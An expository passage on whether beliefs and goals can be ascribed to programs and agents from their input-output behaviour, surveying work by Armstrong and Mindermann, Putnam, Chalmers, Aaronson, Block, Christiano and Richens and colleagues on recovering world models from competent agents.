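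Real programs have limited memory and time, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that these limits may help explain why some interpretations are better than others. Their example is a driver with no memory on a motorway with endless identical exits, who needs to turn off at the second. A driver with a memory would pass the first exit and take the next. The forgetful driver can only take each exit with some fixed probability p, and so succeeds with probability (1 − p)p. This is highest when p is 1/2, where the chance of success is 1/4. This random policy is better than every other policy without memory, so it is no longer true that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. The beliefs we ascribe to the driver also no longer update in the way just described.

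Taking such limits into account doesn't by itself reduce the number of interpretations. A policy that is the best of all policies for some environment is still the best among those a limited system could follow, so every earlier interpretation remains available. Some new ones also appear, because the policy is compared with fewer alternatives. The forgetful driver, for example, is optimal for the motorway only if we exclude drivers who can remember. An interpreter would need a further reason to prefer the new interpretations to the old ones.

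### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Every interpretation so far has made the agent as rational as possible, but people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what someone could learn about a person's goals without assuming that the person pursues them well. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do.

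They divide a person into a reward function R, which says how much the person wants to take each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal. More observation won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation.

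Nobody would accept most of these explanations, and the usual way to dismiss far-fetched explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour but explain none of it. Applied to a chess engine, they would be as follows:

- The engine wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves regardless of what it wants.
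- In each position, the engine wants to make exactly the move it makes, and its planner picks the move it wants most.
- In each position, the engine dislikes the move it makes more than any other, and its planner picks the move it dislikes most.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest description of the engine's policy takes a million bits. No compatible pair can have a much shorter description, since adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" would turn it into a description of the policy. But we can also specify each degenerate pair by describing the policy and adding a short instruction, such as "want whatever this policy does". The degenerate pairs are therefore within perhaps a few hundred bits of the simplest pair possible, so a preference for simplicity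 can't be relied on to exclude them.

Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that fits the same behaviour. Suppose we explain an engine's moves by saying that it wants to win and plans well. We could instead say that it wants to lose, but that its planner picks whatever best serves the opposite of its goal. Both explanations predict the same moves, and they are about equally complex because the reversal takes only a short instruction. The upside-down reading of quicksort works the same way, except that it puts the mistake in a belief about numbers instead of in the planning.

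Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable for a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their arguments is that a full explanation would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation of those people would have to include the exact strength of the effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it. If the reasonable explanation were as short as the degenerate ones, they would be roughly equal in simplicity, so simplicity still wouldn't single out the reasonable one.

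The result's obvious weak point is that it depends on the language used to write the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol and all the others are extremely long. For any two languages, the difference in a description's length has a fixed limit, but that limit can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages chosen. Their result therefore applies only to languages in which the basic operations, such as reversing a goal or searching for the best action, are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. Anyone who designed a language to favour the reasonable explanation would first have to know which explanation that was.

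A small difference in length can make one explanation much more probable than another, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the right one. A common way of preferring simple explanations is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A difference of ten bits then makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another, even if both take a million bits. But differences this small depend on incidental features of the language in which the explanations are written. In the mirror-image case, "maximise wins" and "minimise losses, counted as negative wins" need different numbers of minus signs, and which goal needs the extra one depends on which of them the language treats as basic.

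Another suggestion is to count the time an explanation takes to run as well as its length. The engine that wants nothing still does well on this measure, because its planner doesn't use the reward and so runs as fast as the policy itself. The engine that wants to make whatever move it makes seems to do worse, because its planner has to run the whole policy for every legal move to find out whether the engine wants that move. Armstrong and Mindermann add, however, that a planner with access to the reward's code could detect that the reward merely repeats the policy, and then run the policy once.

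The paper also considers limiting the complexity of only the goal or only the planner. This fails because each degenerate pair already has one very simple half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but we could get round this by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest. These arguments are less formal than the main proof and don't cover every measure of simplicity, but they leave anyone who thinks a better measure would solve the problem with the task of showing that it would.

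Yet people routinely judge what others want, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### From preferences to beliefs

A commenter on Christiano's post, evidently Armstrong, says he had himself shown that preferences can't be deduced from outputs, even with a preference for simplicity. He argues that deducing beliefs from outputs seems to have the same problem. If an agent isn't perfectly rational, the interpreter has to specify its irrationality by hand, so he thinks "prescribing beliefs" is a better term than "ascribing beliefs". He regards Christiano's examples of the Spanish speaker and the dishonest answerer as two cases of this much more general problem.

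The theorem itself doesn't establish this, because it doesn't treat beliefs separately. The observer knows how the environment works, and any false beliefs that the person has are part of the planner. But we can extend it. Suppose the planner takes a set of beliefs B as well as a reward, so that an explanation fits if

p(B, R) = π.

Any set of beliefs is compatible with the policy π, because a planner can ignore the beliefs and return π. The argument about simplicity also carries over, because an agent with no beliefs, no goals and a planner that simply returns π is about as simple as π itself. A chess engine might even believe that every winning line loses and every losing line wins, but still play to win because its planner treats each belief as false. Without some assumption about how beliefs lead to actions, a program's outputs don't rule out any beliefs.

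The comment understates the problem by mentioning only agents that aren't perfectly rational. The woman with the umbrella is perfectly rational in both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, a very strong hand. Only four tens would beat it, and Bob is unlikely to hold the two cards he needs, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the tens. She is rational in both cases, but has opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who is likely to win.

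In another respect, "prescribing" is too strong, because the interpreter doesn't decide alone what the agent believes. Once the interpreter has made an assumption, the agent's behaviour can still show that it doesn't hold a particular belief. Christiano was not looking for a single correct set of beliefs. With stronger assumptions about an agent's goals, an interpreter can sometimes recover much of its world model, its picture of how the environment responds to its actions.

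As with the chess engine's rook sacrifice, the assumed utilities set a threshold, and we can infer from the choice whether the credence is above or below it. If we assume that the woman is rational and that taking the umbrella gains her 10 if it rains and loses her 4 if it doesn't, then taking it implies that her credence in rain is at least 4/14, or about 0.29. If we instead assume a gain of 5 and a loss of 7, it implies a credence of at least 7/12, or about 0.58.

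## Beliefs supplied by the interpreter

A program that returns whatever number it receives can be interpreted as answering whether that number is prime. Given 113327, it returns 113327, and an interpreter could write a codebook in which 113327 means "prime", 113325 means "composite", and so on for every other number. With this codebook, every output is a correct answer. Even a program that always returns 0 could be interpreted this way if the codebook let the meaning of 0 depend on the question.

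The trivial interpretation gives a program beliefs that just restate its behaviour. With a codebook, an interpreter can read the same behaviour as expressing beliefs about anything.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have used this freedom to attack the idea that the mind is a computer program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite-state automaton (a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which). David Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

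Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between states A and B. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. Let s₁ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on up to s₇. Define A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine would. We can do the same for any other machine of this kind by listing the states it would pass through and pairing each one with the rock's physical states at that moment.

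In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but that a deeper problem would remain. In his view, nothing is a computation until somebody interprets it as one, just as a rock shaped like a chair functions as a chair only for someone who treats it as one.

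Chalmers replies that Putnam's pairing covers only what happened in those seven minutes, while a machine's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state paired with neither A nor B. The rule may also include a step from C to D, although the machine never reached C on this occasion. Putnam's recipe pairs no state of the rock with C, so nothing about the rock corresponds to that part of the rule.

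This reply is incomplete. Chalmers shows that an object can meet the stricter requirement for a machine without inputs if it contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. He also found a way to imitate machines with inputs, which is harder. For example, one program might always return 0, while another tests whether its input is prime and then returns 0 either way. If we add a dial and a device that records every input to the first program, each history of inputs leaves it in a different state. An interpreter can pair that state with the one the prime-testing program would have reached. All the required "if" statements are then true, so the first program counts as an implementation of the second. By the same reasoning, a giant table of answers might count as an implementation of every automaton that gives those answers.

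Chalmers's remedy is to describe a machine's state as a list of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the rules must hold for every combination of parts. False implementations are still possible in principle, but they have to grow at every step. A false implementation with three parts would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a correct definition would exclude these too, but he leaves the missing condition open. He accepts that one object can run several programs at once, but holds that whether it runs a particular program is objective.

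In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a particular run. This may matter for theories of consciousness, but it matters less for ascribing beliefs from input-output behaviour, which by definition includes the outputs for inputs that nobody supplies. If an interpreter labels a rock's states to match one game of chess, they can't use the labels to work out what the rock would have played against a different opening.

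### Reading chess moves off a waterfall

Requiring the right output for every input isn't enough if the interpreter can choose the code freely. Suppose a waterfall has a million possible starting states, and each one leads to a different final state. We number the starting states and a million chess positions, and pair each position with the state of the same number. We then label each final state with the best move in the corresponding position. The waterfall passes the test that the rock failed, because if the water had started in state 7, it would have ended in the state labelled with the best move in position 7.

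Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks us to imagine using the waterfall to play chess. We would have to translate a position into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. It seems overwhelmingly likely that working out the last translation would require solving the chess problem itself. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. He has no proof, since a proof would depend on the physics of waterfalls, but if he is right, we can say that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess without appealing to anyone's point of view.

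The comparison also applies to programs. We add up the work of encoding the question and decoding the answer, leave out the work of running the program, and compare the total with the work needed to answer equally well without the program.

| Program | Question | Main work in translating | Main work without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying program with codebook | Is 113327 prime? | Testing whether it is prime | Testing whether it is prime |
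| Trial division | Is 113327 prime? | Reading 1 as "prime" | 168 divisions |
| Quicksort, given a million numbers | Which is smallest? | Reading the first number | 999,999 comparisons |
| Waterfall | What is the best move? | Solving the position | Solving the position |

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A natural definition is that a problem is among the hardest if we can solve every other problem in this group by translating it into that one. But a translator that can also use polynomial time can solve the original problem itself and ignore the other one, so every problem counts as one of the hardest. Computer scientists usually avoid this by allowing the translator only a very small working memory. Aaronson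 similarly argues that a claim that a waterfall plays chess requires a translator too weak to solve the chess problem alone.

Aaronson also considers the objection that the argument assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. An unreasonable notation can make a hard problem trivial. If we wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, the copying program would be a perfect factoring program. He answers that any statement of a computational problem already includes a choice of notation, and that a waterfall problem whose notation required us to solve chess would no longer be just a waterfall problem. We can also test the notation itself by how much computation it requires, because converting 113327 from ordinary digits into a list of factors means factoring it.

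### How much of the "hard work" the test measures

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano wanted to consider all reasonable ascription procedures. He wrote that their main property is that "the ascription itself isn't doing the 'hard work.'" He gave examples instead of a definition and called this the biggest source of informality in his account. Aaronson's comparison makes the idea much more precise for the waterfall and the codebook, in which the interpreter has to answer each question before the program can appear to answer it.

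It gives a less clear result for a single easy question. When quicksort turns 6 and 5 into 5, 6, finding the first number in its output takes about as much work as comparing the two numbers ourselves. The belief that 5 is less than 6 therefore comes about as much from the interpreter as from the program, whereas a belief about which of a million numbers is smallest comes far more from the program. For a single hard question, the work needed to answer without the program isn't well defined, because someone who happens to write "yes" has answered whether 113327 is prime without doing any work. Complexity theory avoids this problem by measuring how the work grows as questions get longer. We could count actual steps instead, but we would then have to decide how much the interpreter already knows.

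The test also doesn't rule out either of two translations when both take little work. The upside-down reading of quicksort reverses the goal and the belief, which takes almost no work however long the list is. Reading a classifier's label as "this is a dog" takes as little work as reading it as "people would call this a dog". So the test excludes codes that contain the answers, but many interpretations remain.

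Finding a translation may take much more work than using it. A Spanish dictionary takes years to compile, but nobody would say that its compilers supplied the beliefs of every Spanish speaker we use it to understand. The dictionary works for sentences its compilers never saw, while the codebook for primes needs a new primality test for each new number. It therefore seems fairer to count the work needed for each further question than the work of finding the code.

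Interpreters who reason from goals can also credit a system with work they did themselves. Suppose a chess engine moves its knight, and after an hour's analysis we discover that the move forces checkmate in eight. This doesn't show that the engine believed there was a mate in eight, since it may have moved the knight only because knights are usually better near the centre. In that case, we alone found the mate. The engine's move did save us some work, since we had one first move to analyse instead of about twenty, but much less than the work of finding the mate.

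### Lookup tables

A lookup table stores an answer for every question and calculates nothing when someone asks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that could hold a conversation. Programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. Each time a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

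Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block thinks, however, that if designers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own.

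The machine could never exist in practice. Block discusses a rough estimate that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly. Aaronson reports that some critics of Searle argue from such numbers that a program small enough to exist could give the same replies only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and ways of reasoning about them. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to make intelligence depend on a program's size. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

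Chess has real lookup tables, called endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. A program can choose a move by looking up the positions it could move to. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess, revoof announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces. It covers about 424 trillion positions.

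Lichess explains that programs generate these tables backwards from checkmates or known wins. A position is won if the player to move can move to one that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The programs apply these two rules until they can label no more positions, and the rest are draws.

In chess endings with a king and rook against a king, a program that searches every line to the end will play the same moves as one that looks up each position in a table, provided that both choose between equally good moves in the same way. We therefore can't tell the two programs apart by their inputs and outputs. If we assume that each program wants to win, we will ascribe the same beliefs to both about which positions are won.

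The table also passes the test that compares the effort of reading an answer with the effort of working it out ourselves, because reading "won" is far easier. This shows that the reader didn't do the hard work, but not whether the table did it or merely stores the result. The program that generated the table worked out the results. Block's answer, that the programmers did the thinking, doesn't fit here, since nobody has thought about most of the 424 trillion positions. If we treat the program and its table as a single computation, it makes sense to say that this computation worked out which positions are won and still has those beliefs. The table alone contains the same answers but not the reasoning that produced them.

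The table alone may still have beliefs. Block was writing about intelligence, and someone can memorise a phone number without any reasoning and still have a belief about what it is. The difference is clearer for beliefs about the rules. Christiano suggests that we might infer a chess program's beliefs about the rules from its play, and the table's moves would suggest that the table believes stalemate is a draw. If stalemate became a win, an engineer could change one line of the generating program or the searching program, and either would then work out the new results. The table would need a new entry for every position whose result had changed. A belief about stalemate therefore seems to belong to the programs that use the rule, although we can infer it equally well from the table's moves.

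Where an answer came from also affects how far we should trust it. Christiano compares two computations that arrive at the same beliefs, one by working them out and the other because somebody wrote in a particular result. He notes that we might trust only the first, even if the written-in result happens to be correct. For example, a program that performs 168 divisions before it returns 1 for 113327 gives us a reason to think the number is prime, while a program consisting only of "return 1" doesn't. Stored answers can still deserve trust. We trust a tablebase because we know how its makers generated it, but we would have no reason to trust an identical table that somebody had filled in at random.

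### Alice and Bob in a simulated room

One of Christiano's examples is a program that answers questions by simulating physics. It sets up a situation, uses a model of how matter behaves to predict what happens next, and reads its answer from the result. In an extreme case, it simulates a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, atom by atom. Christiano says we could ascribe extensive beliefs about them to the program. He admits that this claim depends on what counts as "reasonable", which is vague, and assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure would ascribe those beliefs.

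Suppose that the simulation starts at 12:00 and that in its final state, at 12:07, Alice's glass is in pieces on the floor. The program stores only the positions and movements of atoms, so a reader has to work out which atoms make up the glass and which make up the floor. That takes some effort, but vastly less than predicting from the atoms at 12:00 that the glass would fall. By the cost test, the program did most of the computation needed to reach this belief. But running the simulation added nothing to a belief about the colour of Alice's coat at 12:00, because the reader could have found the colour in the description of the room that the program started from.

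The reader needs more knowledge to ascribe beliefs about Alice's mind to the simulation. The simulation predicts her expression, but to conclude that she is angry with Bob, the reader must know how anger shows in a person's face, voice or brain. If Alice thinks Bob has left the building when he is standing behind her, the simulation doesn't have the same false belief, since its simulated Bob is still in the room. At most, we can say it believes that Alice believes he has left. But to say that, the reader has to ascribe a belief to Alice based on her atoms, which is the original problem with more information available.

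Christiano calls a proposed link between atoms and people a "bridging" hypothesis. Like Putnam's pairing, a sufficiently complicated bridging hypothesis could match the atoms to any story. He suggests accepting one if it explains further facts about people that we already know. For example, a rule that picks out Alice's hand at 12:00 should still pick out something that moves like a hand at 12:05. If the rule needs a new exception every second, it explains nothing, and the story comes from whoever wrote the rule. Christiano hopes that finding a good bridging hypothesis won't be much harder than finding the physical model, because a model that explains facts about people must already contain part of the link. He describes the whole discussion as extremely informal.

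### What an addition program believes about God

A commenter asked whether an addition program has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that he wasn't looking for a single correct set of beliefs and would allow a procedure to ascribe arbitrary fixed beliefs. We could then say that the program has beliefs about the rules of addition, about which operations will please God, or about which triples of numbers are beautiful. He could allow this because these extra beliefs don't affect his definition of universality.

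The cost test treats these beliefs differently. Suppose that, whatever the program returns, we say it believes that God is pleased by addition. We could have written this belief down without running the program, so the interpreter supplied all of it. If the program returns 5 when given 2 and 3, and we say it believes that 2, 3 and 5 form a beautiful triple, the ascribed belief does depend on the output. For long numbers, the program saves us the addition needed to find the third member of each triple. But the idea that such triples are beautiful comes entirely from us, and the belief that 2 + 3 = 5 fits the same output without that idea.

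The interpreter partly supplies beliefs about the rules of addition. The program returns the same output for any two numbers in either order, such as 5 for 2 and 3, so its behaviour fits the belief that order doesn't matter. But no single output expresses this rule, so an interpreter has to notice the pattern and state it.

The commenter's other example, the GIF-to-JPEG converter, turns every GIF into a JPEG. We could explain this by saying that it believes JPEG is the better format and wants to improve people's pictures, or that it believes GIF is better and wants to spoil them. Neither belief varies with the input or helps us predict what the converted picture will look like. The converter's output does depend on which JPEG data will reproduce a given picture, so a belief about that is more plausibly the program's own. JPEG compression also discards fine detail that people tend not to notice.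 The format's designers worked that out before anyone wrote the converter, so the belief that people won't miss the detail seems to be theirs rather than the program's.

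## What known goals and varied tasks add

Suppose a medical program chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor in each patient determines which one can work. The program scores a point for every patient it cures. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this kind of case to show how choices can reveal beliefs once we know the goal. An experimenter sets the hidden factor to 1 with probability α and to 0 otherwise, tells the program what α is, and repeats this for different values of α. The program switches treatments at the value where it expects both to do equally well.

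Suppose treatment A can cure only patients with a 1, and treatment B only patients with a 0. Let x and y be the program's credences that A and B cure a patient they can work on. The expected scores are then αx for A and (1 − α)y for B. If the program switches at α = 0.4, then 0.4x = 0.6y, so it believes that A is 1.5 times as effective as B. To find x and y themselves, and not just their ratio, the experimenter could add a third treatment known to cure 30% of patients whatever their hidden factor. If the program is indifferent between this treatment and A when α is 0.5, then 0.5x = 0.3, so x is 0.6 and y is 0.4.

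All of this depends on knowing the scoring rule, because the same behaviour implies different credences under different utilities, as with the woman with the umbrella. Several recent theorems avoid this problem by taking the goal as given, and show that a surprising amount then follows from behaviour.

### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

Setting the hidden factor is an intervention, a change to the environment rather than an observation of it. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but producing smoke with a smoke machine isn't. A causal model covers both cases. It consists of a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

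In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether an agent that copes well with interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their agent has a known utility function and makes a single decision based on some observations. An experimenter changes the environment, tells the agent what has changed, and records its new policy. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value, adding 2 to it, or turning every yes into a no. We can describe such changes without knowing which variables cause which, so the method doesn't assume the causal knowledge it is supposed to find. The experimenter can also hide some of the agent's observations or choose at random which change to make.

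The lotteries let the experimenter measure credences. Suppose the hidden factor now occurs naturally, and the program scores a point for choosing A when the factor is 1 or B when it is 0. The program chooses A, which shows only that its credence in a 1 is at least one half. The experimenter then announces that they will set the factor to 0 with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. If the program's credence in a 1 was p, it is now (1 − m)p, and the program should switch to B when this falls to one half. If it switches at m = 0.375, then 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.8.

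Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every local intervention and every lottery over such interventions, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility, including all the arrows and probabilities. The intuition, according to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is that to respond well to changes in the immediate causes of its utility, the agent has to take account of how those causes work, then how their own causes work, and so on back.

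Real agents are rarely optimal, so the theorem has a second version for agents with limited regret, which is how far the expected utility of the agent's policy falls below that of the best policy. If the regret is at most δ after every intervention, we can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the worst-case error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may leave out weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

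The theorem fails for a few finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. An agent that cares only about the average has no reason to respond to that variable, so we can't learn about the variable from its decisions. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its utility depends on. This is true of a classifier, whose label doesn't change the photograph, but not of a chess engine, whose move changes the position. Finally, the theorem assumes that we can find out the agent's exact policy under as many interventions as we like. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments we would need if we saw only one sampled action at a time.

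The theorem also requires a lot of competence. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that when the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat the belief that the room is too cold, but its behaviour doesn't support ascribing to it any belief about what its switch does, since it would behave the same way whatever the switch controlled. An agent that kept the room comfortable however we rewired it would have to keep track of what its switch did.

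### Agents that can pursue many goals

We can instead keep the environment fixed and give the agent many different goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

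A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a faulty machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is called the failure rate. If the failure rate is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

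Their algorithm recovers each transition probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose that we want to know how likely the robot thinks it is that pressing a restart button will get a jammed machine running. The machine keeps jamming, so the robot can try repeatedly. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of these ways:

- turn left first, then press the button ten times and have it work at most k times
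- turn right first, then press the button ten times and have it work more than k times.

The robot's first turn shows which it has chosen. If the button really works with probability 0.7, the chances of success are as follows.

| k | Turn left (works at most k times) | Turn right (works more than k times) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best policy turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. We raise k from zero until the robot first turns left, then divide that k by the number of attempts, which gives 7/10 = 0.7. This estimate happens to be exactly right. A robot that faced a button with a 0.65 chance of working would also switch at 7, so ten attempts can't distinguish the two probabilities.

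A less competent robot makes the estimate rougher. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose the worse alternative if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could turn left at 6, where left has a 35% chance and right has 65%, or turn right at 7, where left has 62% and right has 38%. It could not make the wrong choice at 5 or 8, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

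In general, if p is the true probability, N the number of attempts and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, because each attempt takes two steps (reaching the machine to press the button, then seeing the result) and the robot's first turn adds one more. For p = 0.7 and a perfectly competent robot, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with a hundred. If the robot has a failure rate of 0.9, a hundred attempts give the same guarantee as ten attempts by the perfect one. Deeper goals can therefore make up for poor performance, as long as the failure rate is below 1. When the failure rate is low and there are many attempts, the error shrinks faster than this formula suggests.

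The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If the button works only 1% of the time, the error after a hundred attempts could be almost as large as the probability itself. So an agent can be competent without having learned much about rare events.

### Why short-sighted agents reveal nothing

The argument fails for agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability.

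For example, suppose that a robot can press a red or a green button to open a door in the next step, and it presses red. It may believe that red works 90% of the time and green 20%, or that red works 2% of the time and green 1%. It may also believe that both buttons are equally likely to work, in which case either choice is optimal and the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The robot only has to compare the two buttons. The compound goals make it compare the chance that a button works with the chance that it doesn't, and repeated attempts make it possible to estimate the chance from such comparisons.

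Richens and colleagues used more elaborate goals than they needed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment if the agent is optimal at goals with only two sub-goals. The paper also extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random or can't fully observe their environment, although the goals still refer to the environment's real states rather than to what the agent sees. According to the paper, the original proof depends on the agent's ability to tell which of two events is more likely, not on its ability to navigate intelligently.

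### What the algorithm recovered in tests

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then recovered a world model from each agent's choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for three amounts of training and three maximum goal depths.

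| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about competence. The algorithm still worked well for agents with good average performance.

The agents were built to use explicit world models, which made the tests easier. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training and chose the best action according to those estimates. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to exist, without access to the agent's estimates. It doesn't show how well the algorithm would do with an agent that had learned to act without an explicit model.

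The first row is the most informative about beliefs. Deeper goals barely reduce the error for agents with only 500 steps of training. These agents chose according to their own estimates, so deeper goals should bring the algorithm closer to those estimates, whether or not they are true. Most of the remaining error is probably in the agents' estimates, which would mean the algorithm was recovering false beliefs fairly accurately.

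### Competence in some places and not others

Most agents could not meet a guarantee that covers every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that respond only to the current goal and state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. This is less damaging to the original theorem than it seems, because the original proof uses only a small set of goals for each transition, and the agent can fail at all the others.

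Lu and colleagues turn this into a method that checks one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on how often the restart button works, we can conclude that its model of the button is accurate, even if the agent knows nothing about the lifts. Part of their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the goal depth n increases, compared with 1/√n in the general bound of Richens and colleagues, but the rest depends on the failure rate and doesn't shrink. They also prove that, for transitions that don't pass the check, any world model we construct from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment to some extent.

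However, their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it falls within the range that the agent's choices imply. This is useful for certifying that an agent understands the parts of its environment that matter for a task, but less so for finding out what the agent believes about something we don't understand ourselves.

What we can learn also depends on whether we vary the agent's goals or its environment. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose that two features of each state, such as smoke and fire, always change together. An agent can plan perfectly well if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, without knowing whether the fire causes the smoke or the smoke causes the fire. We therefore can't tell which it believes from its success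 at many goals, but we might be able to tell from its response to a smoke machine, which makes smoke without fire.

### A medical program that has seen one environment

If we have seen an agent in only one environment, we usually can't work out its whole causal model, but we may still be able to rule some models out. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much we can rule out. They assume that we can represent whatever guides the agent's decisions as a causal model, but they don't claim that anything inside the agent looks like one. They define a belief as a probability that follows from this model.

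Bellot and colleagues' main assumption is that the agent is grounded. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision it could make there, it assigns each possible result its actual probability. This might be reasonable for an agent that has had plenty of opportunity to try each decision and learn from the results. They also assume that the agent maximises its expected utility, and that the observer knows this utility and how often each result follows each decision.

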